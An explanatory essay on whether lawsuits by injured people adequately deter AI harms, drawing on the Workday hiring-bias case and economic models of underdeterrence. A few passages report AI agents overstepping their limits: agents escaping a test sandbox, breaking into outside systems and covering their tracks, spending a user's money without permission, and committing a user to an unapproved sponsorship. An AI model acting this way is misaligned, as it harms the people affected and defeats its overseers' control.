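# Relying on injured people to sue as a check on AI harms

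## How lawsuits by injured people are supposed to prevent harm

Private enforcement means that private people, rather than officials, enforce a legal rule by suing. American law relies heavily on it. *Litigation and Reform* (Farhang, 2011) reports more than 1.6 million suits enforcing federal laws over the preceding decade, in fields from antitrust to environmental protection, and private parties litigated about 97 percent of them. Tort law, the mostly state-made law under which injured people can claim damages, depends almost entirely on those people deciding to sue. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) face largely the same arrangement.

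In theory, a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it. If it expects to pay for only part of that harm, it may skip precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent, which economists call underdeterrence. How much it can expect to pay depends on a chain of events that begins long before a case reaches court.

### From a rejected application to a payment

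Suppose a woman of 55 applies for a job she could do well. Screening software that has learned to favor résumés like those of the employer's younger staff grades her application low, and she receives an automated rejection. A pending case, *Mobley v. Workday*, gives some idea of how far a person in her position can get. Workday sells human-resources software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023, alleging that its tools discriminate against applicants like him. No court has yet decided whether they do.

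The woman must first realize that something wrong has happened to her. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, called this step "naming" and suspected that it matters more than any later step. Their example was asbestosis. Shipyard workers accepted shortness of breath as a normal result of ten years of installing insulation, and they began making claims only when they stopped seeing it as normal. In hiring, applicants know they were rejected but can't see whether the rejection was wrongful. One Workday feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and gives the employer a grade from "strong" down to "low", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Mobley had unusual grounds for suspicion because he could see a pattern that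 someone who had applied for three jobs would not have seen. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down, in some cases within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Then she has to hold somebody responsible, which Felstiner and colleagues called "blaming". She might blame the employer, the software vendor or her own résumé. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson said that customers keep full control of hiring. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company told the court in November 2026 that two different companies had built the three features at issue, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

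The next step is "claiming", when she complains to the party she blames and asks for a remedy. If that party refuses, stalls or offers less than she wants, the two have a dispute. Kritzer, who studies litigation, extended the sequence into a series of stages and barriers on the way to a lawsuit. One barrier is finding a lawyer. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings will weigh what the case could bring in against what it would cost to prove. The lost chance of one job is hard to price, and showing how a statistical tool treats older people requires expert witnesses, so the case may be worth taking only if many applicants share the expense.

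Filing suit does not guarantee a trial. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday, as Lada, Neal and colleagues (2025) recount in *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*. The judge later rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let a claim of disparate impact proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent.

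To prove the age claim, Mobley must show a significant disparate impact on applicants over 40, identify the particular practice at fault, and show that the practice caused the disparity. Workday argues that the law does not give job applicants such a claim, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have read the law the same way. Workday also says that for most of the people who have joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The judge has not yet ruled on Workday's arguments. But the last one, if accurate, also shows that an applicant can learn little from a rejection about what caused it.

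The final step is collecting the money, which requires a company that can still pay when judgment comes. Almost four years after Mobley sued, the case is still far from a judgment. The hearing on March 9, 2027 is about whether applicants may sue as a group.

Felstiner and colleagues held that potential claims are lost mainly at the early stages, when people do not see an experience as an injury or complain about it only to friends. They concluded that waiving court fees and funding legal services help people who have already turned an experience into a dispute, and may widen the gap between them and everyone else. A cheaper lawyer does not help a job applicant who does not know that software graded her. A court can sometimes close part of that gap by having people notified. The judge in *Mobley* authorized a notice to applicants, who had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs'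 *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from one of the plaintiffs' law firms. More than 15,000 people joined, which was possible because one man had already got through the early stages without any notice.

### Compensation and deterrence

Liability is meant to compensate injured people fully for the harm they suffered and to deter future harm by leading the company responsible, and others watching it, to take more care. A system can fail at one of these aims while doing tolerably well at the other.

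Deterrence depends on how much a company pays and hardly at all on who receives the money, which is why a fine can deter as well as damages. Suppose a faulty hiring tool costs ten applicants $20,000 each. Only one of them sues, and the court awards her $200,000, which covers her own loss and adds punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish or deter. The other nine get nothing, but the company has paid an amount equal to all the harm it did, and if it could have foreseen that result, it had every reason to fix the tool. If a public fund instead paid all ten out of general taxation, they would be fully compensated, but the company would lose nothing.

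If lawsuits are meant to deter harm as well as compensate for it, a victim's decision not to sue affects other people. A rejected applicant who doesn't sue gives up her own compensation and also leaves the next applicant less protected. In a 1983 opinion quoted in *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States* (Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer, 2011), Justice William Brennan wrote that in most private disputes a plaintiff's choice to drop a claim is "of little public concern". He thought civil rights were different because Congress had decided that the whole public has an interest in seeing those rights upheld.

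### Who may sue, and over what

Under negligence, people are liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent, but a careful driver whose brakes fail without warning is not. Under strict liability, people are liable for the harm they cause however careful they were, so a contractor who blasts rock with dynamite pays for the neighbor's cracked wall even if the crew did everything right. An injured person suing for negligence must show what the defendant should have done differently. Strict liability removes that requirement, but she must still notice the harm and trace it to its source.

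A private right of action is a provision in a statute that lets private people sue over its violation. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act contains one, and Mobley is using it. When a statute didn't mention one, federal judges used to infer it fairly freely. Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, traces how the Supreme Court abandoned that practice, ending with *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, which required evidence that Congress intended to create the right. The rule in *Sandoval* barred recipients of federal money from practices with a disparate racial impact. The decision left the rule in place, but private people could no longer sue to enforce it. There is now disagreement over whether AI bills should include a private right of action too.

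In public enforcement, government bodies investigate, sue and impose penalties, as when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination complaints, sues an employer.

A class action is one lawsuit that decides the similar claims of many people, most of whom take no part in it. In September 2026 the *Mobley* plaintiffs asked to bring one against Workday on behalf of applicants nationwide. The 15,000 people who answered the notice are part of a collective action, a related procedure that covers only those who opt in.

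In a qui tam suit, a private person called a relator sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. The main American law allowing these suits is the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. An engineer could sue under the Act if an employer billed a federal agency for safety tests it never ran. The relator need not have suffered any injury, and the government may take over the case.

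### The arguments over private enforcement

Supporters first argue that the people a violation affects are often better placed than a distant agency to detect it, as Stephenson observes, and that government cannot watch every factory or office. This argument is strong for a worker whose employer withholds her wages, but much weaker for a job applicant who knows only that she was rejected.

Agencies have small budgets, and private suits add enforcement that no legislature has to fund, apart from the cost of the courts. Burbank and colleagues complain that critics of the expense of litigation never mention what it would cost to replace it. They suggest that the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, would object to a tax increase large enough for the EEOC to enforce discrimination law by itself.

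Private suits can also continue when officials lose interest or change their minds. Stephenson cites research finding that lobbying by nuclear power operators made enforcement against them less likely. In the Workday case, a newer example, the EEOC had supported Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcement based on disparate impact, as the law firm Pinto Brown notes in *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case*. Three weeks later the judge let Mobley's age claim, which rests on disparate impact, go forward as a collective action.

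Lawsuits also develop the law. Private plaintiffs in housing cases pioneered the use of paired testers, usually one white and one from a minority group, who apply for the same home with similar qualifications. Government agencies later copied the method. In *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, Lancieri (2026) calls private antitrust litigation irreplaceable.

One objection to relying on private lawsuits is that plaintiffs do not bear the full expense their suits impose on courts and defendants, so they may gain from cases that are not worth bringing for society as a whole. A company may settle even a weak claim because defending it would cost more and attract bad publicity, and Stephenson describes "strike suits" that plaintiffs bring to get such settlements. Fear of these suits can discourage useful activity as well as harmful activity. Private plaintiffs can also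 disrupt a regulator's cooperation with an industry, and voters cannot remove them.

Lawyers' incentives are a particular worry in class actions. When each member has only a few dollars at stake, nobody has much reason to supervise the lawyer, who may prefer a quick settlement with a good fee to a better result for the class. Burbank and colleagues agree, but only about cases that the lawyer conceives and controls. The worry does not apply to a suit in which a badly injured client closely supervises the lawyer.

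Neither list of arguments settles which system enforces the law more strongly. That depends on how much money the agency has, how determined its leaders are, and how much private plaintiffs can gain from suing.

### Few lawsuits and too little deterrence

How well lawsuits prevent AI harms therefore depends on how much companies end up paying, as a share of the harm they are legally responsible for. If that share is low enough, companies will skip precautions that are worth their cost. Counting lawsuits can't show what the share is or whether it is that low.

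In *Mobley*, Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, and that the group could include "hundreds of millions" of people, as Law and the Workplace reported in *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The 15,000 people who joined are fewer than two in ten thousand of even one hundred million. That low share does not by itself show that enforcement has failed, because a rejection is not in itself a wrong. Most job openings have more applicants than places, and if the software treats older people fairly, no age claims should succeed.

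The threat of lawsuits may also have already prevented harm. Workday says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. If that is true, and the threat of lawsuits is one reason, then liability has prevented harm that would leave almost no trace in court files. A third possibility is that many applicants suffered discrimination and never found out. Any of the three would explain why there are so few cases.

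Telling them apart requires measuring wrongs without relying on complaints. Felstiner and colleagues sketched a way to do this for radiation exposure. If 30 percent of people exposed to a given dose will develop cancer, and only 10 percent of an exposed group know that they are ill, the difference is the share who have yet to notice. The researchers also suggested reading loan contracts to find house buyers injured by unfair terms, whether or not the buyers had objected. For hiring software, one could compare the grades it gave to older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained in *Mobley* do not include anyone's age.

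## Economic models of when victims sue too little

A company stops taking care when the share of the harm it pays for falls too low. That threshold depends on what its precautions cost and how much harm they prevent. Economists have modeled this since the 1970s, and one hypothetical case illustrates most of their reasoning.

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that controls home heating. A flaw in the software wears out a valve early in 500,000 homes, and each owner pays $200 for a repair, for a total of $100 million. If the company had spent another $10 million on testing, the flaw would have damaged only 200,000 valves, and the harm would have been $40 million. The extra testing would have prevented $60 million of harm, six times its cost. Assume the company knows all this when it decides whether to do the extra testing.

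### Whether an owner sues and whether the company tests

In the simplest model, a victim sues if the chance of winning multiplied by the award exceeds the cost of suing. An owner who has worked out that the software ruined her valve might have a 60 percent chance of winning $200, so her claim is worth $120. Steven Shavell (2003) estimates in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* that starting even a simple suit costs about $5,000, based on 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour. This leaves out the client's own time. No owner would sue alone unless the award exceeded $8,333, assuming the same 60 percent chance of winning. A lawyer working for a share of the winnings would face the same $5,000 cost. The hourly rate comes from a 2001 survey of law firms, so the threshold is probably higher today.

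If every victim recovered in full under strict liability, the company would pay $100 million without testing and $50 million with it ($10 million for the testing and $40 million for the remaining harm), so it would test. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the general result that a company that pays for all the harm it causes minimizes the same costs society would, and so chooses the right level of care.

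If the company pays for only a share q of the harm, it expects to pay q × $100 million without testing and $10 million + q × $40 million with testing. Testing is cheaper when q × $60 million exceeds $10 million, so when q is above one sixth, or about 17 percent. If q is 10 percent, the company expects to pay $10 million without testing and $14 million with it, so it skips the tests. If q is 20 percent, it expects to pay $20 million without testing and $18 million with it, so it tests.

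The same arithmetic applies to any precaution. A strictly liable company takes a precaution only if q exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the harm it prevents. At a q of 10 percent, it takes only precautions that prevent more than $10 of harm per dollar spent. Even at a low q, the company takes some precautions. If a $1 million fix could prevent the same $60 million of harm, the company would make it at a q of 2 percent.

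The number of people who sue can be a poor guide to q, because losses usually vary. In the heating case every loss is the same size, so with a 60 percent chance of winning, about 139,000 of the 500,000 owners would have to sue before q passed one sixth. *The Social versus Private Incentive to Sue* (Miceli 2008) works through an example in which losses are spread evenly between zero and $1,000 and a suit costs the victim $350. The 35 percent of victims who do not sue have the smallest losses, which add up to only about 12 percent of the harm. If the people with the largest losses are the ones who cannot tell what caused them, those who sue would account for a smaller share of the harm than their number suggests.

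A company that gets sued also pays its own lawyers. In Miceli's example, those bills raise its expected cost per accident to about $634, which is more than the victims' average loss of $500, even though a third of victims never sue. Miceli still finds that the company takes too little care, because it ignores victims' legal fees, which are also a cost of accidents. The thresholds for the heating company leave out defense costs, and including them would lower the q at which testing pays.

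### How negligence changes the threshold

Under negligence, a company that tests properly owes nothing, even for the $40 million of harm that remains. If it skips the tests, the amount it owes depends on which harm counts toward damages.

| Rule | Cost if it skips testing | Cost if it tests | It tests when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | q × $100 million | $10 million + q × $40 million | q is above one sixth |
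| Negligence, liable for all the harm | q × $100 million | $10 million | q is above 10 percent |
| Negligence, liable only for harm that testing would have prevented | q × $60 million | $10 million | q is above one sixth |

A careless company that is liable for all the harm has an extra reason to test, because testing also frees it from paying for the $40 million in harm that would have happened anyway. When q is 12 percent, the company tests under this version of negligence but not under strict liability.

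In principle, the law does not work this way, because a careless party is liable only for harm that its carelessness caused. *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2014) credits the legal scholars Grady and Kahan with pointing this out in the 1980s. But the paper says that in practice courts often award full damages when they cannot rule out that carelessness was the cause, and it cites New Jersey malpractice cases in which a raised risk was enough to reach a jury. So the lower threshold of 10 percent may hold in some courts and some kinds of case.

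Uncertainty about causes can also remove the incentive to take care altogether. Testing would have spared 300,000 of the 500,000 valves, so the chance that any particular valve failed for lack of testing is 60 percent, which equals the owner's chance of winning only by coincidence. If courts ask whether carelessness more likely than not caused the loss, every owner meets that standard. If testing would have spared only 200,000 valves, the chance would be 40 percent and no owner would meet the standard. The company would then owe nothing even if every owner sued, although testing would still prevent $40 million of harm for $10 million. Stremitzer and Tabbach favor proportional liability, under which each owner would recover 40 percent of her loss.

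Negligence also does not make a careful company pay for the harm it still causes. Suppose the heating tool is worth $45 million to the company and its customers before subtracting the costs of testing and broken valves. Testing and the remaining harm together come to $50 million, so it would be better not to sell the tool. Under negligence, the company spends $10 million on testing and sells it. Under strict liability, the company would not sell the tool if it had to pay every victim. Shavell calls this a problem of activity levels, and it grows with the amount of harm that care cannot prevent.

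### Too many suits as well as too few

The number of suits can be low without being too low. Shavell (1981), in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, compared what victims gain by suing with what society gains, and found no necessary connection between the two. A victim weighs her own legal costs against the award. Society bears the legal costs of both sides (and of the courts, which the model leaves out), and it benefits when companies prevent harm because they expect suits. The award is not a gain to society, because it only moves money from one party to another.

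In symbols, let h be the loss, and let a and b be the legal costs of the victim and the company. A precaution costing x lowers the chance of the loss from p to r. A victim who is sure to win sues if a < h. Suits are worth having if

r(a + b) < (p − r)h − x

The left side is the expected legal bill once companies take the precaution. The right side is the harm prevented minus the cost of preventing it.

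In Shavell's example of too many suits, a $50 precaution cuts the chance of a $1,000 loss from 20 percent to 10 percent. A suit costs each side $300. Victims sue because $300 is less than $1,000, and the threat makes companies take the precaution. The total cost per company is then $210, made up of $50 for the precaution, $100 in expected losses and $60 in expected legal costs. If nobody could sue, companies would take no care and the total would be $200, all of it expected losses. Suits therefore add $10 to the total, because the precaution saves a net $50 but the expected legal costs are $60.

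In his example of too few suits, the loss is $100, and a $1 precaution cuts its likelihood from 10 percent to 1 percent. A suit costs each side $125, so no victim sues, no company takes the precaution, and expected losses are $10. If victims did sue, the expected total, including precautions and legal costs, would fall to $4.50. Suits would be worthwhile even though each would cost the two sides $250 in a dispute over $100, because the prospect of being sued prevents nine out of ten losses. A victim has no reason to consider this benefit when deciding whether to sue, because she gets none of it.

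Whether victims sue too little or too much depends mostly on how much a company can do to prevent the harm. Shavell shows this in *The Level of Litigation* by holding legal costs fixed at $5,000 for the victim and $16,000 in total, so that victims sue over any loss above $5,000. When precautions do little to reduce accidents, suits benefit society only for losses above $22,888. When precautions are much more effective, the threshold falls to $1,151. A person who loses $7,000 sues in both situations, but in the first her suit costs society more than it saves. No single filing fee or subsidy can correct both situations, because the first calls for a fee of $17,888 and the second for a subsidy of $3,849. A government would have to know how well precautions work to choose the right one.

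In some fields, it seems plausible that people sue too much. Car accidents account for at least half of American tort litigation, but drivers already have reason to be careful because they could be hurt or prosecuted. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, extend the argument to products. Companies lose sales when their products hurt customers, and safety regulations often apply as well, so the threat of suits may add little incentive to make products safer. But companies lose those sales only if customers learn that the product was at fault. An owner who thinks her valve failed because it was old will not switch brands. The rejected job applicants in *Mobley* are not Workday's customers, since employers buy the software, so the market protects them much less than it protects people who buy a product for themselves.

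The heating case has too few suits, but having every owner sue separately would be far worse than having none sue. Under strict liability, even after the company had tested, 200,000 owners with broken valves would spend $1 billion on lawyers. Testing saves only $50 million net of its own cost, so enforcement has to cost less than that. A class action might, because all the owners would share one set of legal costs.

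Settlements also reduce the cost of litigation. In one version of Miceli's example, suits are not worth their cost if every case goes to trial, but they become worth it once the parties can settle. A negligence rule that worked perfectly would be cheaper still. Shavell (2003) points out that companies would take care because they expected to be sued if they were careless, so nobody would have anything to sue over. He concludes that the state should subsidize suits under such a rule, since it would never have to pay the subsidy. Real courts make mistakes, so some suits would still be brought. The heating company, however, has no reason to fear a suit while a claim is worth $120 and costs $5,000 to bring.

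### Multiplying damages

Extra damages can make up for victims who recover nothing, as with the $200,000 award to one of the ten job applicants. The usual formula multiplies damages by 1/q. If q is 10 percent, tenfold damages would make the heating company's expected payments equal the actual harm, which is $100 million without testing and $40 million with it. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, use it to argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

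A smaller multiplier is often enough. Doubling damages would raise the heating company's effective share from 10 to 20 percent, which is above the one-sixth threshold, so the company would test. Only precautions that are barely worth their cost need the full tenfold award. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) gives another reason why a smaller multiplier can be enough, which is that companies that behave worse are usually more likely to be punished, and this already encourages them to behave better.

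To set a multiplier, a court has to estimate q. It sees only the people who sued, so it would have to work out how many others had the same claim and never brought it. The value of q also varies by harm. Tenfold damages would be right where victims normally recover a tenth of their losses, but where they recover half, the same multiplier would make the company pay five times the harm it caused. Craswell observes that the formula therefore needs a separate calculation in each case, and that few if any legal systems do this. American antitrust law instead triples damages for everybody.

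A more basic difficulty is that bigger awards attract more suits, so changing the multiplier also changes q. Hylton and Miceli (2005), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, imagine that one victim in ten sues and a court multiplies damages by ten. If the larger awards lead every victim to sue, the company pays ten times the total harm.

Multiplying damages works even less well in the heating case. When many people have the same small loss, a multiplier either leads to no lawsuits or makes the company pay far too much. Tenfold damages would make each claim worth $1,200, still far below $5,000, so nobody would sue. The same is true of any multiplier up to about 41. At 42, every owner has a reason to sue, and the company can expect to pay about $2.5 billion for $100 million of harm.

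Using data from two RAND Corporation studies of litigation, Hylton and Miceli estimate that damages in American tort cases would need to be about doubled to deter properly. They estimate a multiplier of about one and a half for car accidents and find no reason to multiply damages for medical malpractice. They call the estimates preliminary. Their model assumes that victims always know who injured them and don't sue only when suing is too costly, so the estimates do not cover people who never realize they have been wronged.

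American law would limit the remedy in any case. It reserves punitive damages for especially bad conduct, and merely testing too little might not count. The Supreme Court also treats about ten times compensatory damages as a ceiling, which Calandrillo (2012) says "makes zero sense" economically. Under that ceiling, punitive damages cannot fully make up for a q below about 9 percent.

Miceli describes a way to avoid the extra suits by making the company pay a further sum to the government instead of to the plaintiff. This increases what the company stands to lose without giving victims more reason to sue. It works only if some victims sue.

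### Paying people to enforce the law

Another response is to let someone other than the victim sue and keep the money. An investigator who could claim the full $100 million over the heating tool, with a 60 percent chance of winning, would have a strong incentive to examine the software. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed a similar scheme for law enforcement in general. As Landes and Posner (1974) describe the plan in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, private firms would investigate and prosecute violations, including crimes. A winning firm would keep the whole fine, and a losing firm would pay the defendant's legal costs. England relied on bounties and shared fines for centuries before abandoning them in the nineteenth century, and qui tam suits still use part of the idea.

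Landes and Posner object that private firms would enforce too much. Suppose a violation does $1,000 of harm. An agency can catch every violator and fine each $1,000, or it can catch one in ten and fine each $10,000. The expected fine is the same, but catching one in ten costs far less, so the high fine saves money on enforcement. If private firms keep the fines they collect, however, they can profitably spend up to $10,000 on each conviction. More firms would then take up enforcement, and violators would be caught more often than the government intended.

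They were comparing private firms with an agency that chooses its level of enforcement perfectly, and in their model private enforcement costs no more than public. An agency with too little money, or one whose leaders have lost interest, would do much worse in that comparison. Private enforcers can also enforce too little. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* builds on Polinsky's 1980 argument that an enforcer who earns income from violations loses it when people stop committing them. This applies most to an enforcer with no competitors, who has a reason to let enough violations continue to sustain that income.

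### When regulation does better

Regulators can require the testing before anyone's valve breaks. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

He begins with who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the decision about precautions to the company, which usually understands its own product best. A regulator who wrongly believed that the heating tests cost $70 million would not require them. If the regulator made a small competitor, whose tool ran in a hundredth as many homes, do $10 million of testing, the competitor would spend that money to prevent about $600,000 of harm.

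Two other considerations favor regulation. A company has too little reason to prevent harm if it cannot pay for all the harm it might do, or if it expects to escape suit. The last consideration, administrative cost, favors courts, because they cost money mainly after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check careful companies along with careless ones. For the heating tool, that advantage would disappear if every owner sued alone.

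Shavell concludes that activities with serious risks to health or the environment usually need substantial direct regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care, because the regulator knows too little and the company expects to pay too little. Using both is generally better. The regulator could require basic tests that make sense for nearly any heating tool, and liability would give a company a reason to do more if it knew of a special danger in its own product.

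### The conditions for underdeterrence

In these models, a company takes too little care when four conditions hold at once:

1. A precaution exists that costs less than the harm it would prevent.
2. The company does not already have enough other reasons to take it, such as losing customers or breaking a safety regulation.
3. The precaution costs more than it would save the company in damages and legal bills. Leaving legal bills aside, this means under strict liability that q is below the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it prevents. Under negligence with liability for all the harm, q must be below the cost divided by the total harm.
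4. No multiplied award, fine or tax makes up the difference.

The value of q can fall that far when losses are too small to sue over, when victims miss harms or cannot prove them, or when companies cannot pay. More suits are a good remedy only if they cost less than the net saving from the care they lead to, which is $50 million for the heating tool.

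## Legal arguments about what AI makes harder to notice and prove

Long before AI, victims overlooked harms, failed to prove who was at fault, or had nobody to sue who could afford to pay. Legal scholars disagree about how much AI worsens these problems, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started writing rules to make suing easier.

### Harm that victims do not trace to AI

A person can know she has suffered a loss without knowing that software contributed to it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses a self-driving car with a hospital patient whose doctors use AI without her knowledge. The NTIA, a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, warns that victims of AI discrimination in hiring or lending may struggle to bring claims because proof, "or even recognition", that an AI system led to the harm can be hard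 to come by.

Organizations with security staff might seem more likely to notice and prove harm from AI. In 2026 AI developers disclosed several cases of their models breaking into the systems of outside companies and government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes one case in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a supposedly isolated test environment at OpenAI and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

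It is unclear how much the affected organizations knew before the developers told them. To sue, they needed to know that someone had broken in and whose system had done it. A company's security records may reveal a break-in, but tracing it to an AI developer is harder. The OpenAI agents tried to cover their tracks, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A company that detected a break-in but could not trace it would have nobody to sue until the developer came forward.

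The best reply is that many victims can sue without knowing that AI was involved. A patient whose hospital missed a tumor can sue over the missed diagnosis. During discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, her lawyer may learn that software read the scan. Other AI mistakes are easy to spot. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, mentions reports that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent a user's money without permission, a charge the user could see on a bank statement.

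AI may also help people recognize that they have a claim. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, point out that anyone can describe a bad experience to a chatbot and ask whether the law offers a remedy. They connect this to "naming", the step at which Felstiner and colleagues thought many claims disappear. But the person must first notice that something may be wrong. A job applicant whose rejection looks ordinary has no reason to ask a chatbot or a lawyer about it.

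### Proving fault when several parties contributed

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* story about Sebastian Heyneman, a user who knew what his AI agent had done. He had asked it to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

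It is much less clear who was at fault. A negligence claim requires proximate cause, meaning roughly that the harm was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. Neither the developer nor Heyneman, who had given a loose instruction and gone to bed, could have predicted this particular deal. Some scholars say courts should ask only whether harm of this general kind was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test may establish a duty to take care, but thinks it leaves open how to divide fault between the developer and the user.

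California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability simply because the system acted autonomously, but it does not specify which of them should pay damages.

Yao proposes examining the log of what the user asked for and what the agent did to find where the agent departed from its instructions. Heyneman had authorized the agent to seek access to the event but had never approved a sponsorship. Courts already ask similar questions about employees and contractors. For instance, an employer is generally not liable when a delivery driver crashes on a long personal detour. If an agent strays from its task without checking with the user, Yao would apply that rule together with strict product liability, which tends to place liability on the developer. When a user follows an agent's advice, Yao would instead draw on the law of professional malpractice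 and negligent misrepresentation.

This approach depends on access to the log. A user may have a copy, but a stranger the agent harmed would have to get it from the user or the developer, and would then need an expert to interpret it.

Amir and colleagues, who study AI tools that give legal advice, argue that the opacity of these systems makes fault and causation so expensive to prove that many claims are not worth bringing. Many providers also disclaim liability in their terms of service and describe the product as "legal information" rather than advice. People who used the tool because they could not afford a lawyer would usually need one to sue over its mistakes.

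Herbosch thinks scholars exaggerate how different AI is from other products. Doctors' mistakes raise similar problems of causation, because a patient might have died even with good treatment. Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumor, the delay cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40 to 20 percent, and she dies. Her family cannot show that the delay more likely than not killed her. Many American courts nonetheless award damages for the lost chance, in this case typically 20 percent of the full amount. A court could do the same whether a radiologist or a program misread the scan.

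Herbosch also argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law generally holds a manufacturer liable for such a defect no matter how careful it was, but many courts require the victim of a design defect to show that a safer design was feasible. Herbosch's approach would spare victims from having to prove this, which is one of the hardest parts of the case. They would still have to show that the data were inadequate, and the developer holds the data.

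Some courts have had little trouble holding AI companies liable. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google objected that users could check the answers, and the court replied that the summaries were an expression of Google's own business. But Google alone had built the system, run it and published the results, so the court did not have to divide responsibility among several parties.

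Herbosch argues persuasively that courts can adapt their rules on causation, but he concedes that very complex systems may need special treatment, and he limits his argument to AI that performs specific, targeted tasks. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 could take a much wider range of actions. A favorable rule also does not make a case affordable. The lost-chance rule lets the patient's family recover something, but it reduces the award from which they must pay their experts. Amir and colleagues could therefore be right about the cost even if courts can adapt the law as Herbosch argues.

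AI may bring down some of those costs. Amir and colleagues imagine a traveler whose airline refuses to refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would cost him $500, so he has little reason to pursue the claim, but an AI adviser that charged $10 could make it worthwhile. Such advice helps most in simple disputes, where nobody has to work out how a complex system behaved.

The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, but an AI agent may break into a system without any human meaning it to. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is quoted in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) as saying that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three changes to the law. Paul Ohm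 of Georgetown University is more hopeful about ordinary civil suits. According to Roll Call, he told senators on September 30 that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to handle new situations. He agreed that the intent requirement could limit hacking law, and he too urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

### Wrongdoers who are anonymous or have no money

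A sexual deepfake is a fabricated image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. With current tools, anyone can make one cheaply and post it under a false name. The victim may know at once that the image is fake but have no idea who made it.

In the United States, her right to sue the maker depends largely on where she lives. Many states have passed laws that let victims sue. California, for example, allows a claim against a person who creates and shares such an image without consent. Elsewhere she may have to rely on older claims, such as defamation or intentional infliction of emotional distress. A 2022 federal law allows suits over the sharing of intimate images, but it does not clearly cover fabricated ones. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would cover them and set damages at $150,000 in an ordinary case, without requiring the victim to prove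 the size of her loss. The House would also have to pass it for it to become law.

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule, and the Act does not let victims sue. The removal process starts only after the victim finds the image and reports it.

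Her rights against the company whose AI made the image are less certain. A California amendment that took effect in 2026 extends liability to those who knowingly help others make or share deepfakes, and puts pressure on companies that keep providing services to deepfake pornography sites after receiving notice. In other states she might argue that the image generator was a defective product because it should have refused the request. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability for content other people provide. Lawyers dispute whether it covers an image the company's own AI generates. Since January 2026, people have brought such claims against xAI over sexualized images its chatbot Grok produced.

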